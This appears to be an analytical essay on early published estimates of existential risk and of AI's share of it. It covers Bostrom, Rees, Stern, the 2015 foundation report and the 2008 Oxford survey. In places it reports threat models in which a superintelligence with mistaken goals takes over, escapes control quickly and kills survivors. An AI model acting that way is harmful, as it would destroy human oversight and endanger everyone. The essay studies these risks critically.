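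The absence of visible alien civilisations is only weak evidence about humanity's future, because it limits the combined probability of all the steps from dead matter to interstellar travel and does not show which step is hard. Suppose there are ten billion suitable planets and each has a 1 in 10 billion chance of completing every step. If the steps up to the present human stage already have a chance of 1 in 10 billion, every civilisation that gets this far could survive and we would still see no others. If those steps have a chance of 1 in 100,000, only 1 in 100,000 civilisations that reach our stage completes the rest. The same observation is therefore compatible with any level of future risk from almost none to near certainty. We might also see no one because advanced civilisations stay at home or are hard to detect.

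Attempts to derive a number from the argument had little success. Several works cite an unpublished 2006 paper by Robert Pisani, a statistician at Berkeley, for an estimate of extinction risk, but Beard and colleagues found no version of it online. They knew of one other attempt, from 2017, whose formula includes the number of nearby civilisations that have reached humanity's level. That attempt did not include an estimate of this number, so it produced no final figure for the risk.

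### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute's website The Uncertain Future was a questionnaire about when human-level AI would arrive. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), who made it, criticized the best-known futurists in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* for each concentrating on a single story. They warned that even experts become overconfident about a future they can easily picture. They therefore asked users for a probability distribution on each part of the problem, such as how long computer chips would keep improving or how much computing power a model of the brain would need. Many users found that the future they had considered the main one had less than half of the total probability.

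The tool included disasters only as possible delays to AI. Its front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, what would happen if a catastrophe interrupted research, and what would happen if methods of boosting the human brain sped it up. Users gave one distribution for nuclear war and another for every other disaster big enough to set AI back by decades or centuries.

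Few people have a ready-made view about the yearly risk of nuclear war, so the makers listed published opinions beside the questions. One came from Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who put the chance of war between major nuclear powers at 1% a year. Many of the opinions had a button that loaded the makers' interpretation of the opinion as a distribution. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn users about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, and advise them to make their own estimates, but the buttons made that advice harder to follow.

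Bostrom's name appeared under the question about non-nuclear disasters, beside an argument about survivorship. A disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so humans will always find a past without one, however high the risk has been. His button entered −4.0, −2.699 and −1.4057 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the distribution. According to *A8 Math*, the site's technical explanation, such inputs are logarithms of the expected number of disasters per year. The logarithm is to base 10, since Hellman's 1% a year was entered as −2. If *r* is the yearly rate, the chance of at least one disaster in the 60 years from 2010 to 2070 is 1 − e^(−60*r*).

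| Percentile | Input | Disasters per year | Chance of disaster by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −4.0 | 0.0001 | 0.6% |
| 50th | −2.699 | 0.002 | 11% |
| 95th | −1.4057 | 0.039 | 91% |

For Bostrom, the site's method averages the chance of disaster over the whole distribution, which gives a total probability of about 23%. The middle value of 0.2% is not a total probability. The average is about twice the 11% in the middle row because the few very high rates contribute so much. It is also close to the 25% that Bostrom had published as a minimum, though his figure had no deadline and the site did not explain how its makers had arrived at their numbers.

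If the makers did intend to represent Bostrom's overall view, they put it under the wrong question. His total included nuclear war, which had its own question, and AI, which disasters delayed in this part of the model. *A8 Math* treats nuclear and other disasters as independent and combines them by adding the two probabilities and subtracting their product. Hellman's button for nuclear war works out at about 48% by 2070. A visitor who pressed it and Bostrom's button for other disasters would therefore get a 60% chance of disaster, which counts the nuclear risk twice.

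The site also listed the doomsday argument among the opinions, but made an arithmetic error. It credited Leslie's book with an estimate of 0.4% to 0.8% for the whole period to 2070, then restated this as 0.67% to 1.3% per decade, ten times the rate the first estimate implies. The per-decade figures are probably correct, since Leslie's estimate of 30% over five centuries is about 0.7% per decade.

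### The share that comes from AI

The doomsday argument can raise the overall risk but cannot show how much of it comes from AI. Suppose that AI accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points that the worked example gave to the smaller total, and all other dangers for 3. After the update, AI accounts for 39 points and the other dangers for 59. Both have grown about twentyfold, so AI's share stays at 40%, and checking whether that share was right to begin with requires studying AI itself.

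The proportions can shift a little if some dangers would strike sooner than others. If humanity went extinct this century, around 70 billion people would ever have lived, and the argument favours that total over one of 200 billion by nearly three to one. People who expect AI soon could argue that this slightly raises AI's share of the risk, but they would need separate evidence that AI is coming soon.

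The doomsday argument is harder to apply to AI than to asteroids. If a superintelligence killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with thinking machines, those machines might belong in the argument's reference class. The outcome would then count as a very long future, and the argument would be evidence against it. Such an AI is also a poor candidate for the Great Filter, because alien AIs that had spread across the galaxy should be as visible as their makers would have been if they had spread instead.

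Bostrom's simulation argument is a partial exception, since it points to a particular cause of extinction, but it does not help estimate the danger from AI. Future civilisations might run so many simulations of their ancestors that most people with experiences like ours would be living in one, and whoever runs a simulation can switch it off. In 2002, Bostrom roughly ranked possible causes of sudden extinction and put the shutdown of a simulation we live in third, just above badly programmed superintelligence, though he offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion.

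### Reviews of the methods

In 2013 Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared methods of estimating existential risk on nine criteria, including the effort required and accuracy in other fields. The simplest method was holistic assessment, in which someone thinks about the risk and gives a probability. In more structured methods, an assessor could divide the risk into separate threats and estimate each one, or list pieces of evidence and say how strongly each supports survival or extinction. In an example from Beard and colleagues, human adaptability might give 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to not surviving, with the other 60% left uncommitted.

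Tonn and Stiefel proposed showing the results of every method to a panel of experts and then asking the panel for holistic estimates, rather than choosing one method as the best. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, objected that this could take numbers out of the context in which they made sense. Some estimates are meant to be accurate, while others are meant to draw attention or to give people a figure they can agree on. Hellman, for instance, deliberately kept his nuclear estimate low so that more people would take it seriously.

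Two years later, Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on a scale from very low to high. Four of these methods are relevant to the early estimates of AI risk.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
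| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The Uncertain Future was an early attempt to build one for AI. Beard and colleagues caution that when evidence is scarce, a network's results depend heavily on the starting probabilities chosen for it.

The ratings are also informal judgements. In a 2018 working paper, Rowe and Beard rated one person's opinion as high for its ability to handle uncertainty. The later rating was at the opposite end of the scale, although they had defined the criterion somewhat differently in 2018.

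Beard and colleagues did see one use for theoretical arguments. They might supply a better prior, which is useful when there is little evidence to correct a poor one. Gott's version could do that, at least for the total risk. Carter and Leslie's version is less suitable because it needs a prior as an input.

Of the 66 sources in their review, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Combining opinions creates a further problem. Suppose three people give superintelligence a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 90%, 10% and 50% chance respectively of causing extinction. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives a 25% risk of extinction. But multiplying each person's own answers gives risks of 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

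## Overall extinction figures from philosophers, scientists and economists

Between 2002 and 2015, a philosopher, an astronomer, an economist and a Swedish foundation published figures for the risk of disaster to humanity or its civilisation. AI was usually one of several dangers they considered. The figures were at least 25%, 50%, about 9.5%, 10–20%, and 0–10% for AI alone. These differences do not necessarily reflect disagreement, because the figures cover different outcomes over different periods, and the economist did not offer his as a forecast.

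### Bostrom's 25%

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and did not specify a time period.

The figure covers every kind of existential disaster, not only extinction. Bostrom called a fairly sudden extinction a "bang" and a permanent failure to develop a "crunch". In a "shriek", people or their successors develop, but only into a very narrow version of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value.

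Bostrom described two ways to estimate the risk. In the direct method, an assessor lists the possible disasters, gives each a probability, adds them up and subtracts the total from one to get the chance of success. The addition works only if each probability is the chance that this disaster is the one that ends humanity's prospects. An assessor who instead estimates how likely each disaster would be on its own will count some futures twice. For example, two independent dangers of 30% each add up to 60%, but the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

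The indirect method reasons from general features of the world instead of guessing about particular technologies. Bostrom considered the lack of evidence for aliens, the doomsday argument, the simulation argument and the psychology of risk. He suspected a "good-story bias". Films often show heroes beating back an invasion but rarely show everyone dying without warning, so sudden extinction may seem less plausible than it should. Correcting for this would shift probability towards dangers that make dull stories, and might raise the total estimated risk. But he found the research on how people misjudge risk ambiguous, and warned that findings about personal risks may not apply to human extinction.

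It is hard to see how these arguments lead to 25%. Bostrom thought that the lack of any sign of aliens was weak evidence about humanity's chances, and that applying the doomsday argument to humanity's actual situation would be a mistake. That leaves the simulation argument as the main support for the figure. He wrote that the indirect arguments together add important constraints, but that he had no room to give the details. He also didn't publish the separate probabilities that the direct method needs. A reader who thinks 25% is too high or too low therefore can't find the step where they disagree with him.

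### Where superintelligence stood in his ranking

Bostrom published a rough ranking, by likelihood, of what he called "bangs", meaning sudden disasters that cause extinction. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we live in third and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The rest, in order, were engineered diseases, accidents with nanotechnology, something unforeseen, physics experiments that go wrong, natural diseases, asteroids and comets, and runaway global warming.

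If three dangers are each ranked at least as likely as superintelligence, superintelligence can account for at most a quarter of the total risk from bangs. Even if bangs made up all of a 25% risk, AI would account for at most 6.25 percentage points. The ranking sets no lower limit, because the fourth item can be far less likely than the third.

This limit applies only to bangs, but AI also appears among Bostrom's shrieks and whimpers. The first shriek is a human mind, copied into a computer, that improves itself until nobody can compete with it. The second, "flawed superintelligence", is a machine that takes over and carries out faulty goals its makers gave it by mistake. The third is a repressive world government, which a small group might set up if it controlled the first superintelligence. Bostrom thought the shrieks had substantial probability. He also worried about a whimper in which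 machine intelligences and copied minds reproduce so quickly that competition eliminates everything people value that isn't economically productive. Counting all of these, AI could easily have accounted for more than a quarter of his total, even though it ranked only fourth among the bangs, the best-known part of his list.

### Even odds for civilisation

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty. His figure includes collapses that could leave hundreds of millions of people alive, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk.

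The extinction risk implied by Rees's figure depends heavily on the chance that a collapse would kill everyone, for which he gave no number. Even odds of collapse would mean a 10% risk of extinction if one collapse in five killed everyone, but only 0.05% if one in a thousand did.

The subtitle of the book's American edition, *Our Final Hour*, refers to "terror, error, and environmental disaster". Rees also wrote about machines that might surpass humans, but he was more worried about biology in the near term, and bet $1,000 that a biological attack or accident would kill a million people by 2020. He didn't say how much of his fifty-fifty estimate came from AI.

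In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, included superintelligent machines among the possible causes of human extinction but gave no probability for them. He used numbers mainly to show how a government might reason about disasters whose likelihood nobody knows. For example, he valued the survival of the human race at $600 trillion and supposed that a particle accelerator had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of destroying the Earth. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, which a government can compare with the benefits of the research.

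Posner also proposed working backwards from what a government spends to the probability of disaster that its spending implies. If a government spends $6 million a year on a programme that would completely prevent a $600 trillion disaster, and refuses to spend more, it is behaving as if the yearly chance of disaster were no higher than about 1 in 100 million. One can ask whether that figure is sensible without estimating the true probability. The method would work for AI too, but it estimates how seriously a government takes the danger, not how great the danger is. Bostrom cited Posner in 2013 for the point that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice.

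### How a discount rate became an estimate

The economist Nicholas Stern led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government, which published it in 2006. Much of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, so Stern had to decide how much their welfare should count against costs paid now. Many economists give future welfare less weight simply because it is in the future. Stern thought that unfair, and accepted a small reduction only because there might be nobody left alive to benefit. He set the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year for this purpose.

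An assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year gives a 90.5% chance of surviving a century (0.999 to the hundredth power) and a 9.5% chance of extinction. Welfare a century from now therefore keeps 90.5% of its weight.

Rowe and Beard classify Stern's 0.1% rate as a number meant to help people agree, not to predict anything. They think Stern chose a rate that his audience would not consider too low, because most of them wanted a higher discount rate. A critic who preferred 1.5% a year would have given welfare a century away only 22% of its full weight. If that rate reflected only the risk of extinction, it would imply a 78% chance that humanity dies out within a hundred years. The critics did not believe this, and had other reasons for discounting the future, such as the impatience people show when they save and borrow. Stern's 0.1% covers extinction from any cause and does not include a separate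 estimate for AI.

In 2013, Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for this century "fairly typical" and cited two sources in a footnote. One was Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, which Bostrom converted to 9.5% over a hundred years. The other was an informal poll at a 2008 conference, where the median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Bostrom warned that the respondents might not represent experts in general.

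The two numbers are very close to the ends of Bostrom's range, so the range probably came from them, although he also knew many of the people who had thought about the question. They are weak support for the word "typical", because one is an assumption in a report about something else and the other is the median answer from a single audience. Both are also about extinction, whereas the 10–20% is supposed to include catastrophes that people survive. If Stern and the audience were right about extinction, the figure for existential risk should be somewhat higher.

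Bostrom gave no separate figure for AI in 2013. He listed machine intelligence, biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology among the technologies that might carry significant existential risk, and argued that the great bulk of the danger comes from human activity. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some reason to expect it to survive them for another hundred years, but it has no such record with machines more intelligent than itself.

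### The 2015 range for AI

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) gives probabilities for two levels of disaster from AI and other great dangers. The Global Challenges Foundation, set up by the Swedish financier László Szombatfalvy, published the report. An "infinite impact" means that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The "infinite threshold" is a lesser disaster that could set off a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, wrote the chapter describing the twelve dangers, and Dennis Pamlin, who worked for the foundation, wrote the rest, including the chapter on probabilities.

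The figures are for the next 100 years, except for climate change, where they are for 200. Pamlin and Armstrong found no numbers at either level for a collapse of the global economic and political system or for bad global governance. For the other ten dangers they gave these:

| Danger | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Threshold ÷ impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |
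| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 50,000 |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate | – |
| Asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 77 |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 67 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 1 |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |

The last column, which is not in the original, shows how unusual AI is. For every other danger with two figures, a disaster at the threshold is at least fifty times as likely as an infinite impact. The gap is widest for pandemics because, as Pamlin and Armstrong explained, a disease leaves roads, power stations and farmland intact for the survivors. They expected no such chance to recover from an AI disaster, because an AI powerful enough to reach the threshold would probably be powerful enough to cause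 an infinite impact, and would escape control very quickly. In their executive summary, they repeated the Singularity Institute's argument about goals and resources, and concluded that, for an extremely intelligent AI, extinction is more likely than any lesser harm.

This assumption largely determines AI's share of the total. At the threshold, the other dangers add up to about 22%, so even at 10% AI would be less than a third of the combined risk. At the level of infinite impact, they add up to only about 0.14%, so AI would make up almost 99% of the risk at 10% and more than half at 0.2%. If AI's figure were zero, the largest remaining item would be the 0.1% for unknown consequences. Pamlin and Armstrong didn't add up their figures, and these sums are rough, since some dangers overlap and some have no number. Taken at face value, though, the table is consistent with AI being anything from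 none of the risk of infinite impact to nearly all of it, and it includes nothing that would narrow that range.

The estimates for AI also had the weakest evidence behind them. Pamlin and Armstrong called AI the danger people knew least about. They said that even people who thought dangerous AI was possible could not describe it in detail, and that no one could simulate even a simple version to get data. They described the estimates as "guesstimates by interested experts", from a small group that included many people with a passion for AI. The figure for asteroids, by contrast, was calculated from a large amount of good data. They said that all the numbers were very rough and that some might change by orders of magnitude, but that even a poor first estimate might start a discussion that led to better ones.

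Rowe and Beard complained that the foundation's method was not transparent, and it is hard to reconstruct. Risk experts met at FHI in January 2014, and financial experts met in London the next day, but in the executive summary Pamlin and Armstrong describe these workshops as discussions of which dangers to include. According to Rowe and Beard, Pamlin and Armstrong relied for AI's probability on the 2008 conference poll and on a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel and its readers' comments. They didn't explain how they got from these sources to 0–10%. The poll's median for extinction through AI was 5%, which is the midpoint of that range. But the poll's median for nanotechnological weapons was also 5%, and Pamlin and Armstrong listed the same poll among their sources on nanotechnology, where their estimate was 0.01%, five hundred times lower than the median. They may have had good reasons to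 trust the poll on AI and not on nanotechnology, but they didn't explain the difference.

A range that starts at zero could also mean either that different people gave different answers or that one well-informed person could not narrow the answer down. Rowe and Beard observe that journalists and policymakers tend to reduce any range to a single number, by taking the middle or one of the ends. They add that a very wide range can persuade people that so little is known that they may ignore the danger. Rowe and Beard argue instead that a high upper limit is a reason for concern if more evidence fails to lower it. They recommend stating the assessor's confidence alongside each probability, as climate scientists do, which would show that the figures for AI and asteroids are different kinds of estimate.

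The very small numbers in the table need caution for another reason, which Bostrom gave in 2013. When an analysis finds that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much greater than the probability it gives. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the work on super-volcanoes contains a serious mistake, and that the real risk in that case is 1%. This alone adds 0.001% to the risk, more than thirty times the 0.00003% in the table. Allowing for mistakes would raise the figures for the natural dangers but reduce AI's share only a little, because 0.001% is still tiny compared with 10%.

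### Putting the figures on one scale

If a danger has a constant probability *r* of striking each year, the chance that it strikes at least once in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. Pamlin and Armstrong give the example of a 1% yearly risk, which comes to 63.4% over a hundred years. They used centuries because small yearly risks grow considerably over that time, and they cited the rule that insurers hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 199 in 200. A danger exactly at that limit, 0.5% a year, has a 39% chance of striking within a century. Their highest figure for AI, 10% a century, is only about 0.1% a year, so an insurer who looked one year ahead would leave it out.

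A probability *P* over *T* years converts to a risk per century of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(100/*T*), assuming a constant rate. Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes 1 − 0.7^0.2, or 6.9% per century.

| Figure | As published | Outcome | Per century at constant risk | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% in 500 years | Extinction | 6.9% | Included, no share given |
| Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25%, no period | Existential disaster | Cannot be converted | Fourth among bangs, also in other groups |
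| Rees, 2003 | 50% by 2100 | End of present civilisation | 51% | Discussed, no share given |
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% a year | Extinction | 9.5% | None stated |
| Bostrom, 2013 | 10–20% by 2100 | Existential catastrophe | 11–23% | Named, no share given |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0–10% in 100 years | Infinite impact from AI | 0–10% | The whole figure |

The figures from Rees in 2003 and Bostrom in 2013 rise slightly when converted to a full century, because less than a hundred years remained until 2100. On this scale, Leslie's figure, Stern's figure and the lower end of Bostrom's 2013 range are fairly close together, between about 7% and 11%. The total from the foundation's table falls in that range only if the figure for AI is near the top of its own range, because the other risks in the table add up to about 0.14%.

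Bostrom's 2002 estimate of at least 25% can't be converted to a rate per century because he gave no time period. The minimum would be 25% per century if he meant one century, 5.6% if he meant five centuries, and less than 0.3% if he meant ten thousand years. He may well have meant the whole future, in which case no constant rate fits, because any constant risk above zero adds up to near certainty over a long enough time. Someone who gives humanity a 75% chance of avoiding disaster forever must expect the risk to fall almost to zero at some point. The 10–20% he reported in 2013 is therefore not evidence that he had become more optimistic.

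Constant risk is a poor assumption for a new technology, though it is reasonable for asteroids, which hit the Earth at much the same average rate in every century. A superintelligence poses no danger until it exists, and the danger may then be concentrated in the first few years, while its makers find out whether they got its goals right.

Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk over the next hundred years, all of it between the fortieth year and the sixtieth. The constant-rate formula gives a 2.6% risk for the first twenty-five years, when the true figure is zero. For the twenty years that carry all the risk, it gives 2.1% instead of 10%. Over two centuries it gives 19%, although the true figure is still 10% because no risk remains after the sixtieth year. Converting a forecast about AI to a constant yearly rate therefore discards the forecaster's beliefs about when AI will arrive.

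### Which figures depend on one another

The estimates in the six publications were not all independent. Bostrom cited Leslie's book several times in his 2002 paper and thanked Leslie for commenting on it. He also thanked Hanson, Bill Joy, Robert Pisani and Brian Atkins, a founder of the Singularity Institute. Bostrom cited no one else's number in support of his 25%, so it is not a copy of Leslie's 30%, but the two men had read each other's arguments.

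The later figures are more closely connected. Bostrom and Sandberg's 2008 poll supplied the higher of the two numbers behind Bostrom's "fairly typical" range and was one of the two sources for the foundation's figure on AI. The other number in Bostrom's footnote was Stern's discount rate, and the foundation's other source on the probability of disaster from AI was a blog post and the comments under it. A reader in 2015 who took the foundation's range as confirmation of Bostrom's would have counted some of the same poll answers twice. Bostrom had also helped to arrange FHI's work with the foundation, and Pamlin and Armstrong list Sandberg among the workshop participants.

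## The 2008 Oxford survey on global catastrophic risks

The poll behind Bostrom's 19% took place at an FHI conference at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. Bostrom and Rees had each published a single total, but this poll asked the same people questions in the same form about AI, war, disease and nanotechnology, so its estimates for different dangers can be compared. Sandberg and Bostrom published the results in the five-page *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). They called the survey informal and told readers to take it with a grain of salt.

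### The people who answered

The conference launched the book that contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Several of the book's authors spoke, most of them specialists in fields other than AI. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) cover comets, exploding stars, the influenza of 1918, nuclear terrorism and insurance. Only one of the roughly twenty lectures was mainly about AI, and Yudkowsky gave it on the last morning. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say whether people filled in the survey form before or after hearing it.

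The survey report doesn't identify the respondents. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) calls the invited speakers leading experts, but the survey went to "participants", who may have included people who only came to listen. Ronald Bailey, who covered the conference for the American magazine Reason and whose travel expenses FHI paid, described the opening audience as small in *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* By his account, Bostrom told the audience that the biggest risks included nuclear war, engineered plagues and nanotechnology arms races, and were probably decades away. Bailey's summary of the opening also includes Rees's even odds for civilisation, so some respondents may have had that number in mind when they gave their own.

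Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people received the form or how many responded. The only available figure is 13 respondents, which *Database of existential risk estimates*, a 2020 post written for the group Convergence Analysis, attributes to an appendix to the review by Beard and colleagues. That figure may be unreliable, because the same appendix says that the AI predictions had no time frame, although Sandberg and Bostrom clearly give one.

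If 13 people responded, each median is the seventh-lowest answer. Two more respondents with very low estimates would have moved it down to what had been the sixth-lowest. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so this could have lowered a median of 5% to 2% or 1%.

### The questions and the medians

The survey asked participants for their "best guess" at the chance that each of eight dangers would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. A separate question asked for the overall risk of extinction. The table gives the median answers and, in the right-hand column, the extinction median as a share of the median for at least a billion deaths.

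| Danger | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
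| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% | – |

AI appears to be one of the smaller dangers at the survey's lowest level of harm, a million deaths, which respondents thought nuclear terrorism was more likely to cause. They rated AI and nanotechnological weapons as the most likely causes of human extinction, each five times as likely as nuclear war.

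The rows don't all count deaths in the same way. The questions on war, nuclear terrorism and AI covered everyone killed by that cause before 2100, while those on pandemics and nanotechnology accidents covered only the single worst event. Ten wars that each killed 100,000 people would therefore reach the one-million threshold, but ten such pandemics would not. This matters little for the extinction estimates, because extinction can happen only once.

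The 5% for AI is an unconditional estimate, and the survey didn't ask how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100. Two respondents could therefore have given the same answer even if one thought superintelligent AI was much more likely to be built, but less dangerous, than the other did.

The question about overall extinction, which produced the 19% figure, also left unclear whether a peaceful replacement of humans by their successors would count. The survey's AI question ruled this out by asking about people "killed". When FHI's staff wrote extinction estimates on a whiteboard in 2014, their question excluded being replaced by something better.

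Respondents could add dangers of their own. Several added a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, shortages of resources, or threats that nobody could yet specify. Others suggested asteroids, physics experiments and contamination brought back by space probes. Respondents disagreed about what governments should do about AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding them, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the right people developed them first.

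### Adding up the medians

The eight extinction medians add up to 17.58%, slightly less than the 19% for the total. But the sum counts nuclear war twice, because "all wars" includes it. Without the separate 1% for nuclear war, the sum is 16.58%, which seems to leave about 2.4 percentage points for risks not on the list, such as asteroids and climate change.

Two other categories also overlap in a way that subtraction can't fix. A war fought with nanotechnological weapons belongs in both, yet the median for those weapons (5%) is higher than the median for all wars (4%). Respondents may have expected terrorists to use the weapons, or an arsenal to escape control in peacetime. Or the two medians may come from different people, since the person who gave the middle answer to one question need not have given the middle answer to the other.

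For the same reason, the medians for individual dangers need not add up to the median for the total risk, even when the dangers don't overlap. Suppose three people each put the total risk at 10%, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nanotechnology, and the third to disease. The answers for AI are then 10%, 0% and 0%, so the median is zero, as it is for the other two dangers. The three medians add up to zero, while the median for the total risk is 10%.

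The share of the risk that a typical respondent gave to AI is the median of each person's answer for AI divided by that person's own total. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers but did not publish this calculation. Dividing the median for AI (5%) by the median for the total (19%) gives about 26%, but this can differ from the typical respondent's share. In the example with three people, the same division would give AI no share, even though one of them attributed all the risk to it.

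### Why AI's median doesn't fall

The median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction is the same as the median for a billion deaths, while for every other danger it is at most half. Respondents probably thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest, as Pamlin and Armstrong later assumed.

The equal medians of 5% are only weak evidence that most respondents thought extinction was as likely as a billion deaths. Suppose that all 13 people answered both questions and that nobody gave extinction a higher probability than a billion deaths, which would be contradictory. At least seven must have put a billion deaths at 5% or less, and at least seven must have put extinction at 5% or more. Since there were only 13 people, at least one was in both groups and answered 5% to both questions. The other twelve could all have thought extinction less likely than a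 billion deaths.

The median estimate was 10% for an AI disaster that killed at least a million people and 5% for one that killed at least a billion, so respondents apparently thought such a disaster could kill millions of people but fewer than a billion.

In his lecture, Hanson pointed out that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, which means that multiplying the death toll by a given factor always divides the probability by the same amount. The survey's median estimate for nuclear war falls from 30% to 10% as the death toll rises a thousandfold, from a million to a billion. The world's population in 2008 was about 6.7 billion, so extinction would require only 6.7 times as many deaths as the billion-death scenario. If the same law held up to that point, the chance of extinction through nuclear war would be about 7%, but the respondents' median estimate was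 1%. For AI, the same calculation gives about 4%, and their median estimate was 5%.

Respondents seem to have expected war and disease to leave survivors, perhaps in remote places or among people with natural immunity. Unlike a virus, a superintelligence could search for the people it missed.

### Biases and missing answers

One of the two biases Sandberg and Bostrom named is unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher probability to a thing when its parts are listed separately. For example, people's separate estimates for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to add up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole. If this effect were strong here, the estimates for the eight dangers should add up to more than the estimate for the total risk, but they add up to slightly less. The total may also have been too high, though, because respondents had just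 read the list of eight dangers. The list also divided some dangers more than others, with two rows each for nanotechnology and nuclear weapons but only one for AI. Separate rows for AI accidents and AI weapons might have produced a higher combined figure for AI.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Four days of lectures on catastrophe would make almost any disaster easy to imagine. The heuristic could have raised or lowered estimates of the risk from AI, since respondents had never seen an AI disaster but many of them had probably seen films about one. They had at least heard about such biases, though that does not mean they corrected for them. The book launched at the conference includes a chapter on the subject, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, which Yudkowsky (2006) had drafted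 two years earlier, and James Hughes lectured on the over-optimism, over-pessimism and fatalism that recur in predictions of the end of the world.

Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, but noted that some might have meant zero rather than no opinion. If so, leaving them out may have raised the medians. Suppose that ten of 13 people gave a figure for extinction through AI, and that their answers were 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The median is 5%, but it falls to 3% if the three blanks are counted as zeros. Blanks could matter more for AI and nanotechnology than for war, because a person who thinks a technology is fantasy may not bother to give a number.

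The survey also had a selection effect, since few people who thought the subject silly would have spent four days at a conference on it. The attendees had been talking to one another, too. Beard and colleagues point out that averaging many opinions cancels out errors only if people judge independently, which is hard to ensure at a conference.

Four days after the conference, Sandberg himself questioned the method in a blog post, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008). He wrote that simply asking people for likelihoods invites bias, politics and confusion between how probable something is and how much it worries them. He listed bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and unforeseen disasters as the top existential concerns at the meeting. The first three are near the top of the survey's ranking and the fourth wasn't on the form, so the medians may partly measure how much each risk worried respondents.

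Many of the same people recommended better methods the next day, at a workshop on 21 July. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) records the workshop's advice that governments should assess such risks with prediction markets, peer review and the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again.

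### What happened to the 19%

Some academic writers passed on a warning when they cited the number, as Bostrom did in 2013. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, writing on biosecurity in 2017, said the survey's estimates were probably "highly subjective and unreliable".

The caveats were easier to lose in press coverage. In 2016 FHI and another Oxford group, the Global Priorities Project, published a report that cited both the survey and Stern's discount rate and said that a reasonable estimate was hard to make. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* said that, by "the Oxford experts' calculations", human extinction was reasonably likely, at 0.1% a year and perhaps as much as 0.2%. The lower figure matches Stern's assumption, and the higher one probably comes from the survey, because a 19% risk between 2008 and 2100 works out at about 0.23% a year. If so, the figures came from an assumption and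 a survey, not from a calculation of the risk.

A July 2018 Vox article gave a "5 to 19 percent chance" of human extinction by the end of the century. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post from the same year, could not identify the source of the 5%. It may have been the survey's median for AI or for nanotechnological weapons. If so, the lower figure covered only one risk, while the upper figure covered all of them.

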